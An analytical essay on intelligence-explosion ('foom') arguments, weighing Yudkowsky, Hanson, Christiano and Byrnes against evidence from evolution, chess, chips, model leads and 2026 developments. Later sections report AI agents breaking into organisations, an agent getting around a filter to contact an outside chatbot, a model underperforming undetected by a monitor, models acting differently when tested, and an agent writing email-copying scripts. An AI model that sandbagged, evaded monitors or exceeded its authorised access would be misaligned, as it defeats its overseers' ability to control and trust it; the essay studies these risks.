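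The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people could, and those could design better ones still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

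Good's argument is easy to question, because each machine might be only slightly better than the last, and the gains might shrink to nothing. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the size of the gains as an open problem. He also thought Good had set the starting point much higher than necessary, since an AI that was poor at most things but unusually skilled at programming might be able to begin the process.

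### Improving the improver

Natural selection produced better brains, but those brains did not improve natural selection, which still worked through mutation, recombination and differences in survival. People then used their brains to invent farming, writing, science and computers. These inventions made later ones easier, but people could not use them to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, so the inventors themselves hardly changed. An AI could find a better way to reason and install it in itself, and the improved AI would then look for the next improvement.

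Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* that selection of roughly constant strength had improved brains at a steady or accelerating rate, and that brains of roughly constant design had improved knowledge exponentially or faster. From this history, he expected growth to be faster still once the improver was also improving.

An AI can work on getting more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. Yudkowsky called the extra thinking ability it gains from this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He expected better algorithms to bring the highest return and extra copies of the same mind the lowest. Ten people working for ten years can usually do things that a hundred people can't do in one year, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. And no number of chimpanzees can replace one human engineer. He therefore thought Hanson, whose model of the future economy relied on large numbers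 of copied human minds, would underestimate growth.

Yudkowsky deliberately assumed that the AI would try to improve as fast as it could and that nobody would try to stop it. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still expect regulators or cautious developers to slow the process down.

### How much depends on the return

The effect of different returns is easiest to see in a simple equation:

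```
dA/dt = c × A^p
```

Here A is the AI's ability, t is time in years, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how strongly the AI's present ability affects the speed of further improvement. If A doubles, the speed rises by a factor of 2^p, which is about 1.4 when p is 0.5, 2 when p is 1, and 4 when p is 2. Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 1 per year.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
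|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows p for an AI that improves itself and researchers have no agreed unit for A. When p is 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as the end of the year approaches. No real machine could do that, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of electricity, would have to slow the growth before then.

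*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses an economic model of research to explain where p might come from. In this model, A is how efficiently AI uses a fixed supply of computing power, and AI does all the research, so the amount of research labour rises in proportion to A. The exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, where λ is how much extra labour helps and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ exceeds β, which makes p greater than 1. For example, if λ is 0.7, p is 1.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.8 when β is 0.9.

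Even then, growth may not be fast enough to count as a foom. For p above 1, the equation predicts that A becomes infinite after 1/(c(p − 1)) years. If p is 1.1 and c is still 1, that takes ten years, and A reaches only 2.87 after the first year, compared with 2.72 under exponential growth. Measurements of AI ability are far too rough to distinguish the two. Conversely, if p is exactly 1 and c is 50, ability doubles every five days, which would count as a foom even though the growth is only exponential.

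Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* that self-improvement would either peter out or "go foom", meaning accelerate extremely quickly, because keeping it at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. A reader objected that the growth rate can take any value, so no line separates fast from slow. Yudkowsky told another reader that human timescales are a tiny part of the possible range, much as the temperatures people can survive are a tiny part of those in the universe.

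The speed of AI research depends partly on human speeds, which weakens the comparison with temperature. People do the early work, build the computers and supply the electricity. Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue that agents would outcompete tools, applies here too. If 5 percent of each round of improvement consists of waiting for a factory or a person's decision, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the round by at most a factor of 20. A year's progress would then take about 18 days, which would be frightening but still far from growth without limit.

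### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to the chain reaction in a pile of uranium, though he warned that he was not arguing from the analogy. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. For an AI, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

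If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half an improvement on average, then a quarter, and so on:

```
1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2
```

If each improvement to an AI leads to an average of k further improvements, and k is 0.5, the first improvement yields two in total, counting itself, before the process dies out. If k is 0.9, it yields ten. If k is above 1, each round produces more improvements than the last. With k at 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first improvement produces roughly 117 on its own.

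How fast this happens depends on how long each round takes. In the first man-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes and had risen about 16,000-fold when Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

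An AI that had to build a chip factory before each improvement would progress slowly, like a nuclear pile whose chain reaction depends on delayed neutrons. One that rewrote its own software or rented more servers could finish a round of improvement in hours. Yudkowsky expected an AI to choose quick rounds even if each brought only a small gain, because small gains compound. An investment that returns 0.1 percent an hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the returns continue, which beats one that returns a hundredfold in a year.

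The improvements might not keep coming, and each round of self-improvement must include time to find out whether a change helped. Karnofsky had asked how a program could judge changes to its own general intelligence without trying them out in the world. Checking whether a change makes a program faster takes minutes, but checking whether it improves the program's judgement about people might take months.

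Most equations for self-improvement treat growth as continuous and ignore how long each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if rounds never become shorter than some minimum, growth without limit by a fixed date is impossible, however much each round adds. Growth can still be very fast. Suppose that an AI adds the square of its present ability in every round, which resembles the p = 2 case. Its ability stays finite but goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. Reaching the last figure takes five weeks if a round takes a week, but two and a half years if a round means training a new model for six months. The length of a round is therefore worth measuring, and the paper suggests that governments might require leading developers to report it.

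If k is below 1, the result is what Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle", perhaps because each equal gain in ability takes exponentially more computing. For example, if an AI invests 1,000 units of work and its return is the natural logarithm of that investment, it gains 6.9 units. Reinvesting them raises the next return only to 6.91. If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", which he described as roughly Hanson's view, in which AI makes the whole economy grow faster and people have some chance to react. An explosion happens only if k is well above 1 and the rounds of reinvestment are short.

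*Why AI may not foom* argues that an intelligence explosion may fizzle because a program that is 25 percent efficient can double its efficiency only twice before it is perfect, and programmers usually find the biggest gains first. The argument is right for a fixed task such as sorting a list, but it is weaker for general intelligence, because nobody knows how far today's methods are from the best possible ones. Two more doublings would be too few for an intelligence explosion, but twenty would make an AI about a million times as efficient.

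### Spare hardware and sudden insight

Yudkowsky also expected sudden gains in addition to the steady feedback. In *Hard Takeoff* he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents a great many. With a fairly crude algorithm, 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times as fast, cutting the fifty years to five. But every later software improvement would run on 10,000 times as much hardware and so bring a correspondingly larger gain. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which can push k above 1 without changing how the atoms behave.

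Computers also have an advantage in speed, since a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second while a processor carries out billions of steps. Yudkowsky calculates that a mind running a million times as fast as a person's could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. In about 21 hours, it would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing.

Yudkowsky expected the biggest jump to come when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. The AI would have to understand the field well enough to rewrite its standard textbook, not just be able to alter code.

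The argument from spare hardware applies best to an AI built cheaply on a small cluster. Today's leading models need large numbers of specialised chips, which most badly defended computers lack. Stolen machines might let an agent run more copies of itself, but they would be much less useful for training a successor, because training requires very fast connections between chips. In 2013, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that the first advanced AI might already be using so much hardware that it would be hard to speed up. He answered that such an AI would probably have poor algorithms, and so more to gain from better ones. That seems plausible, but then the speed of the explosion depends on how hard the better algorithms are to find, which can't be inferred from the amount of spare hardware.

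### From internet access to physical technology

The "typical" intelligence explosion Yudkowsky described in 2013 begins in a single project, perhaps at a hedge fund, a university, a government agency or a company such as Google. The AI starts improving itself, and the improvements do not level off. Its builders might have made a breakthrough that lets it understand its own algorithms, or someone with money might have run existing algorithms on an unprecedented amount of computing power. Yudkowsky was very unsure what signs of ability the AI would show along the way, or how its builders would respond. He thought the period before superintelligence might last years, months, days or seconds, a far wider range than the "weeks or hours" he gave in 2008.

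A superintelligent program needs a way to affect the physical world. In one version of the scenario, the AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins from their genetic sequences. It then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promise results within 72 hours. It uses the proteins they make to build molecular factories, which produce faster processors and other technology without human industry.

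Part of this scenario has since happened. In 2020 AlphaFold, a narrow program from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of single proteins accurately enough that many biologists considered the problem largely solved, but this did not lead to molecular factories. Predicting the shape of an existing protein is much easier than designing a new machine out of proteins, and designs that look right on a computer often fail in the laboratory. If the AI needed a hundred rounds of trial and error, each depending on the last, they would take 300 days at 72 hours per round. To finish within a few weeks, it would have to get nearly everything right within the first few attempts.

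Yudkowsky allowed that a superintelligence might find a cleverer route than the one he described. It also would not need molecular factories to do great harm, since the 2026 agents broke into a company's computers using only an internet connection. But a takeoff measured in hours is least believable in its physical steps, because faster thinking does not speed up chemical reactions.

### Evidence from evolution

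Yudkowsky's main historical evidence was the evolution of the human brain. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees'. By the dates he used, our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to evolve from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to evolve into modern humans. If improvements to intelligence became rapidly harder to find, he argued, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

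He supported this with population genetics. A mutation that raises an animal's fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. For an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is about 770 generations. If the advantage were only 0.3 percent, the chance would fall to 0.6 percent and the time would rise to about 7,700 generations. Sharply falling returns would therefore have nearly stopped the growth of intelligence, which the fossils do not show.

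Yudkowsky raised two serious complications for his own argument. First, selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as our ancestors came to depend on it, so the same gain may have required stronger selection. Second, much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from language, which let knowledge build up over generations, and a species may cross that threshold only once. He replied that humans might be barely across it, since they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another as computers could.

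Language models make the second complication more important. They are trained on most of what people have written, so they already have much of the benefit of accumulated knowledge and cannot gain it again. The evolutionary record makes it unlikely that intelligence reaches a limit just above the chimpanzee or human level. But the record is much too coarse to distinguish a p of 0.9 from a p of 1.1, and natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction rather than skill at designing brains.

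### Evidence from chess and computer chips

Progress in computer chess is ambiguous evidence for a fizzle. Each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of points to a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, so steady gains in rating require exponentially more hardware. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the same progress could equally well be called exponential, because Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten.

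Yudkowsky was more interested in what better software had achieved. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 and needed only 2.4 billion. In a match between them, Deep Rybka 3 would win about 95 percent of the points with a fifth of the computing power.

This example clearly shows algorithms improving faster than hardware, which helps explain why Yudkowsky did not think a self-improving AI would have to wait for new chips. But people wrote the better programs, and Deep Rybka's strength at chess did not help them write the next one, so the program was not improving itself and its k in the chain reaction analogy was zero.

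Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years or less, comes closer, since engineers use computers to design computers. In the simplest version of the argument, computing speed doubles every 18 months while researchers think at a constant speed. If the researchers were programs running on those computers, the first doubling would still take 18 months, but the next would take 9 and the one after that 4.5, so speed would become infinite after 36 months. This is the p = 2 case, because the computers' speed grows in proportion to itself and also makes the researchers faster.

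Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law kept the same slope up to the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards, since the trend depends on how well and fast engineers think, and much better engineers should outpace it. His argument was the stronger one, because a trend that depends on human researchers is a poor guide to what happens after something else replaces them.

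The new trend would not necessarily be explosive. Chip companies have had to spend exponentially more on research to keep up the pace, and the separate trend in the speed of individual processors broke down in 2004 even though the industry had more engineers than ever. Factories also take years to build. By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much in an intelligence explosion, which weakens his most vivid example of the feedback he described.

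Yudkowsky admitted that he could make only qualitative predictions. The historical evidence supports no more than that, though it is enough to reject the claim that self-improvement must fizzle. Even Paul Christiano, who succeeded Hanson as the leading defender of a gradual takeoff, gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. But the historical evidence can't supply a value for p or k, because in evolution, chess and chips, whatever made the improvements was outside the process or changed slowly. Estimating those values requires measurements of AI doing AI research, which did not exist in 2013.

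### What the 2025 book still needs

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a superintelligence built with methods anything like today's would kill everyone. The argument starts with a superintelligence that already exists, so it does not depend on whether AI took hours or decades to reach that level, or on whether people or machines did the research. In the book's extended story, an escaped AI called Sable gains a great deal of power while still far from its final intelligence.

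The book's argument does depend on the weaker assumption that at some point an AI becomes able to overpower humanity if it tries, and that developers cannot safely test beforehand what it will do after that point. They would have to succeed on the first attempt, using methods they had tried only on weaker systems.

Rapid self-improvement would make this assumption much more plausible. Suppose the dangerous AI is 100 times as capable as the most capable AI developers have studied. If that increase happens in a single step, they have no intermediate models to learn from. If ability rises by 10 percent with each new model, they can study about 48 intermediate models and correct some of their mistakes along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that none of those models would have a real opportunity to take over, so good behaviour in all 48 would not show how the next one would behave. Tests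 in which models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested partly support this reply. But a gradual rise would still give people more chances to notice a problem and stop, as much of the book urges them to do.

The book's claim that it is extremely hard to give a smarter machine the goals one wants is also a reason to doubt the fastest version of foom. An AI that wanted to preserve its goals would face the same difficulty when designing a successor, and might delay building one until it had a solution. The 2013 calculation did not include this possibility.

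### Whether language models test the theory

Language models have improved publicly over several years, through enormous spending by large companies, which does not look much like a foom. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, argued that this is no evidence against one, because he expects the dangerous AI to have a different, still undiscovered design that learns more like a human brain does.

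Byrnes thinks that a fairly simple method of learning underlies human intelligence, since people with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors can learn physics and programming. Language models acquire human abilities largely by imitating text, so they became useful long before they could work out much for themselves. A system that did not imitate people would lack this head start and would seem almost useless until it could figure things out on its own. After that, it might need very little further work to surpass everyone. Byrnes guesses between zero and thirty person-years of research. Even at the upper figure, a team of a hundred could finish in under four months if the work divided evenly.

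Byrnes's argument depends little on an AI improving itself. The sudden rise comes from people finding the missing idea. This is closer to what Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011, when he compared the arrival of a powerful tool to computers overtaking people at arithmetic. A defender of foom who adopts Byrnes's argument therefore gives up much of the mechanism Yudkowsky described in 2008, although the result would be just as abrupt.

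Byrnes has one good precedent in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned Go without human games to imitate. Within three days of training, it went from random moves to beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Karnofsky's doubt about trial and error still applies to subjects such as medicine, politics and engineering, which a computer cannot simulate exactly as it can Go.

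Yudkowsky is right that slow progress with one design does not prove that progress with another will be slow. But by the same reasoning, almost nothing that people can currently observe would count against his view. He could explain a stall in language models as what he expected, and continued improvement as progress in a design that was never the dangerous one.

Some future observations would count against Yudkowsky's forecast. If language models and their direct descendants came to surpass people in nearly every field, the dangerous design would turn out to be theirs rather than a different one, and their gradual improvement would be direct evidence against foom. His forecast would also be wrong if a brain-like system took many years and huge sums of money to get from its first promising results to human level. Neuroscience could provide less direct evidence against it by showing that human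 intelligence depends on a great many specialised mechanisms that engineers would have to reproduce one by one.

Two of these tests could come too late to be useful, so it would help if people who hold this view named in advance some important tasks they think language models will never manage. Each one that a language model then completed would be evidence against the idea that the dangerous design has yet to be invented.

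## Whether one project could pull ahead suddenly

Yudkowsky expected a foom to happen inside a single project. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the economy grow far faster, but he expected the gains to spread. According to a summary of the debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1 percent, while Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

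### Many small innovations

Hanson's imaginary company UberTool had a real counterpart in the engineer Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the potential of computers long before most people did, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

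Hanson thought the same was true of minds. Someone could plan a city with better streets and pipes than New York, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies mostly in what it already contains. He expected an AI's ability to come mainly from a vast stock of knowledge and routines, and only a little from its overall design. If he was right, no team could build that stock alone. A team would have to buy, copy and trade, and its rivals would improve along with it.

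Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had improved too small a part of the work. Suppose a tool makes one activity 50 percent more productive. If that activity accounts for 5 percent of a team's performance, the team improves by 2.5 percent. If it accounts for half, the team improves by 25 percent and has much more to put into the next round of improvements. Engelbart could make documents easier to edit, but he could not improve the brains that thought of what to write. A company that produces only 1 percent of the innovations it uses has the same problem, because making its own research 50 percent more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5 percent.

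On this account, a project can pull ahead only if it produces most of its own progress. Yudkowsky expected that an AI capable of doing research would do so, while Hanson thought the rest of the world would always contribute far more than any one project.

Hanson also looked at what earlier leaders had gained from the three events he counted as greatly and lastingly raising the world's growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. But when farming spread through Europe, Africa and Bali, the invading farmers supplied only about 20 to 50 percent of the later population, because local people learned to farm too. Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500 and has about 4 percent today. Allowing for emigrants, Hanson estimated that starting the Industrial Revolution had multiplied the region's share of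 descendants by less than 2.5. He attributed the shrinking advantage to information spreading more easily and to trading partners needing one another.

Hanson called this a useful but weak guide, and it rests on only three events. Counting descendants also understates how much power a lead can bring. Western European states ruled much of the world during the same centuries, and Hanson accepted that a country with the best machine intelligence might dominate as Britain once did.

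Shared growth might not be safe either. Yudkowsky feared that many AIs growing together would easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal system. Hanson thought they would obey existing laws because they would depend on those laws for their own protection.

### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for gradual change in 2018. His test, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, growing 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. If Christiano is right, people will live through several years of very fast growth before the most extreme changes begin.

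He reasoned that anyone who can build a powerful machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that the worse one would still have been worth a lot of money. The same applies to self-improvement, because before an AI is great at improving AI, another that is mediocre at it will already have sped up the work.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why output might not provide this warning:

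- Regulators can delay useful products for years. He thought AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car.
- An AI that was planning to seize power could hide how capable it was until it no longer needed to. GPT-6 Astra can already underperform without a monitor noticing when OpenAI tells it to, although that does not show that it would do so on its own.
- A steady rise in ability can have a sudden effect. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was the first that could fly at all, and nuclear bombs had no slightly weaker forerunner.
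- Self-improvement may take off abruptly when k, the number of further improvements that each one makes possible, passes 1.

The argument about k is weaker than it sounds. If k is 0.999, one improvement leads to about 1,000 in total and then the process stops. If k is 1.001, the process never stops, but the number of improvements per round takes nearly 700 rounds to double. With one round a week, that is more than 13 years. A sudden takeoff requires k to jump well past 1, or the rounds to be extremely short.

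Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was again the step from chimpanzees to humans, which took a short time by evolutionary standards. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his point with a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. AI companies look hard for anything that would make their products more useful, so they should miss fewer such gains. Yudkowsky partly accepted the point about selection but did not think it implied a smooth rise.

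Readers tried to settle the question with data from language models. The GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on one standard test of text prediction. Gwern replied that nobody could have said beforehand which score would make a model useful. Christiano offered to forecast jobs and revenue instead, which is a better answer than pointing to the smooth trend because people care about those effects.

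Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 69 percent chance that his test would come out in his favour, about 4 points lower than before the debate. The test remains unresolved because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. But weaker AI has arrived first and found customers. In August 2026 The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion, which is less than 0.05 percent of world output.

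### How each side scored the past

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that DeepMind's new Go program was evidence against Hanson's view. The program discarded centuries of human knowledge about the game and played better as a result. It used a single neural network and four of Google's AI chips, with no market of specialised firms supplying the parts. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously challenging a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast, so the result favoured his side of the debate more than he had expected.

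The rise looks less sudden over a longer period. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* suggests that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, thirty years before AlphaGo reached a superhuman level. A University of Alberta timeline also shows that researchers at DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh independently trained networks to predict expert moves in late 2014 and early 2015, several months before AlphaGo won its first match against a professional. The basic idea was therefore available to others, as Hanson would expect, but DeepMind turned it into a decisive lead very quickly.

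Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero a very small piece of evidence. People had long built simple tools that beat humans at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list, and he had never claimed that they would build no more. His claim was about ability across the whole range of work in an economy. His reply is fair, because Go has exact rules and a program can play millions of games against itself.

The result also bears on Karnofsky's remark, in Karnofsky and Tallinn, that people had mostly written the winning chess algorithms themselves. That was a reasonable account of chess in 2011. In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. According to *Truth From Zero?* (2017), it needed only the rules of a game and a lot of hardware to train itself to a near-perfect level. Self-teaching had become the better method for chess, but it relied on being given the rules,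 and the world outside games does not come with a complete set of them.

Yudkowsky later said GPT-3 further supported his view. He recalled Hanson expecting AI to need separate training for each kind of task, whereas GPT-3 handled many kinds with one fairly simple design. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly wrote, in a comment under Yudkowsky's post on AlphaGo Zero, that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had beaten many kinds of specialised programs by adding computing power to a standard design.

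*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a long 2023 LessWrong post, checked such claims against the 700 pages of the original debate and found no clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple designs would generalise so widely. GPT-3 also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson considered essential. GPT-3 is therefore evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how general one system can be, and for Hanson's view of what the system has to absorb first.

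The post scored the other predictions as follows.

| Question in the debate | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky was right to say no |
| Will AI come before computer copies of scanned human brains? | Yudkowsky was right to expect AI first |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson was right to say yes |
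| Do improvements to one AI project readily help others? | Hanson was right to say yes |
| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Hanson was right to put more weight on computing power |
| Does the right design make human knowledge unimportant? | Unclear, with an edge to Hanson if language models matter more than Go programs |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Closer to Hanson, if the question is about how much work separate advances take |

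Overall, Hanson did a little better. The clearest miss was Yudkowsky's rough estimate that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in leading training runs doubled about every six months, growing roughly 65,000-fold. One person chose and judged the questions, and several of the original statements were vague enough to read either way, so the overall score matters less than Yudkowsky's error about computing power.

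The two verdicts on sharing need qualifying in 2026 because they were based largely on researchers reusing one another's published methods, and the leading companies now reveal much less about how they build their models. AI systems have also begun to share work directly, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Hanson was right that sharing would be easy, but nearly all of those agents were copies of a single model. Sharing between copies strengthens a single project, as Yudkowsky expected.

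Yudkowsky and Christiano found it harder to score each other's predictions, because both expected fairly steady trends until something dramatic happened. In late 2021 they discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Two weeks earlier he had called a different result slight evidence for Christiano. A jump on one benchmark can support Yudkowsky's account of how research feels up close, but it doesn't show that a jump in economic or military power will follow.

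### How long leads have lasted

Since 2024, the leading publicly known AI model has changed often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for the longest after GPT-4, at just over three months. The count is by model, so it includes cases where a company overtook its own earlier model, and a company could lead for longer than any of its models did.

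Models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Hanson once wrote that he could hardly see a leading project getting much more than a year ahead. He was discussing copies of human brains, but his estimate fits language models well so far.

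A lead of a few months is harmless only while progress takes months. If ability grows exponentially, the leader's advantage over a rival who is L months behind is

```
advantage = 2^(L/D)
```

where D is the number of months ability takes to double.

| Time for ability to double | Advantage from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
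| 1 week | more than 100,000 times |

The record of close competition is therefore good evidence about progress at the present speed. It would stop being reassuring if AI research accelerated greatly and rivals stayed the same number of months behind. Rivals might catch up sooner, because the methods that accelerated the leader's research would speed up theirs too, but a leader that kept those methods secret could pull away.

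The scale of spending also looks unlike that of the small basement project Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres for AI. Spending on this scale is beyond a small team and hard for a large one to conceal. One company could still pull ahead, since the cost limits the contest to a few rich competitors. The spending is also weak evidence about the undiscovered, brain-like design that Byrnes expects, which might need much less hardware.

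### A sudden jump, and models kept inside

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are the most striking evidence of sudden progress in 2026. The test puts an AI in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September, less than six months after the release.

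Part of the jump may come from how such tests turn ability into a score. Suppose a game takes 20 correct steps and any mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 77 percent of the time wins about 0.5 percent of its games. At 94 percent per step it wins 29 percent, and at 97.7 percent it wins 63 percent. ARC-AGI-3 does not score games this simply, but the example shows how a moderate gain in reliability can produce a large jump in score. Epoch's index, which averages over many tests, rose at close to its usual rate during the same period.

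The order of the results also supports Christiano's view. A weaker version, built by a competitor, came six weeks before Astra. But six weeks is much less than the years of warning he expected from the economy. The software around the model also made a big difference. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9 percent in one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers.

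Rankings of public models can miss a lead because companies use their newest models before releasing them. Unreleased models produced OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts and ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Google at first restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI reserved Astra's full hacking ability for a small group of testers. A company's true lead could therefore be larger than the index suggests, or smaller, because its rivals have internal models too. Outsiders cannot tell which, and this seriously weakens any argument against Yudkowsky that relies on the public record.

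### Warning and time to react

The incidents of 2026 gave developers warnings, and the developers acted on some of them. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

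OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning about the model. Later that month, after an agent in training got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had also unexpectedly written scripts to copy emails, though it never ran them.

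All this is much closer to what Christiano expected than to a foom. The warnings came from systems that could do damage but could not overpower everyone, and developers had weeks to respond. But the pauses were voluntary, and the August ones were short. Shelving a public release also does not stop a company from using the model internally, which is where the kind of intelligence explosion Yudkowsky feared would begin.

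Developers were also slow to notice some of these incidents. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. These delays were tolerable because the agents did not become much more capable in the meantime. In a takeoff lasting "weeks or hours", the developer might not learn what was happening until it was over.

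Close competition makes it less likely that one project will dominate, but it also makes it harder for any project to pause. A typical leading model stays on top for seven weeks, so a two-week pause uses up more than a quarter of that time. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor and Transformer, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

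Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that companies coordinate the pace of progress and let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Outside evaluators would do more than coordination to expose a hidden lead, because they could see a model that has never appeared in a public ranking.

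## Whether AI research done by AI is speeding itself up

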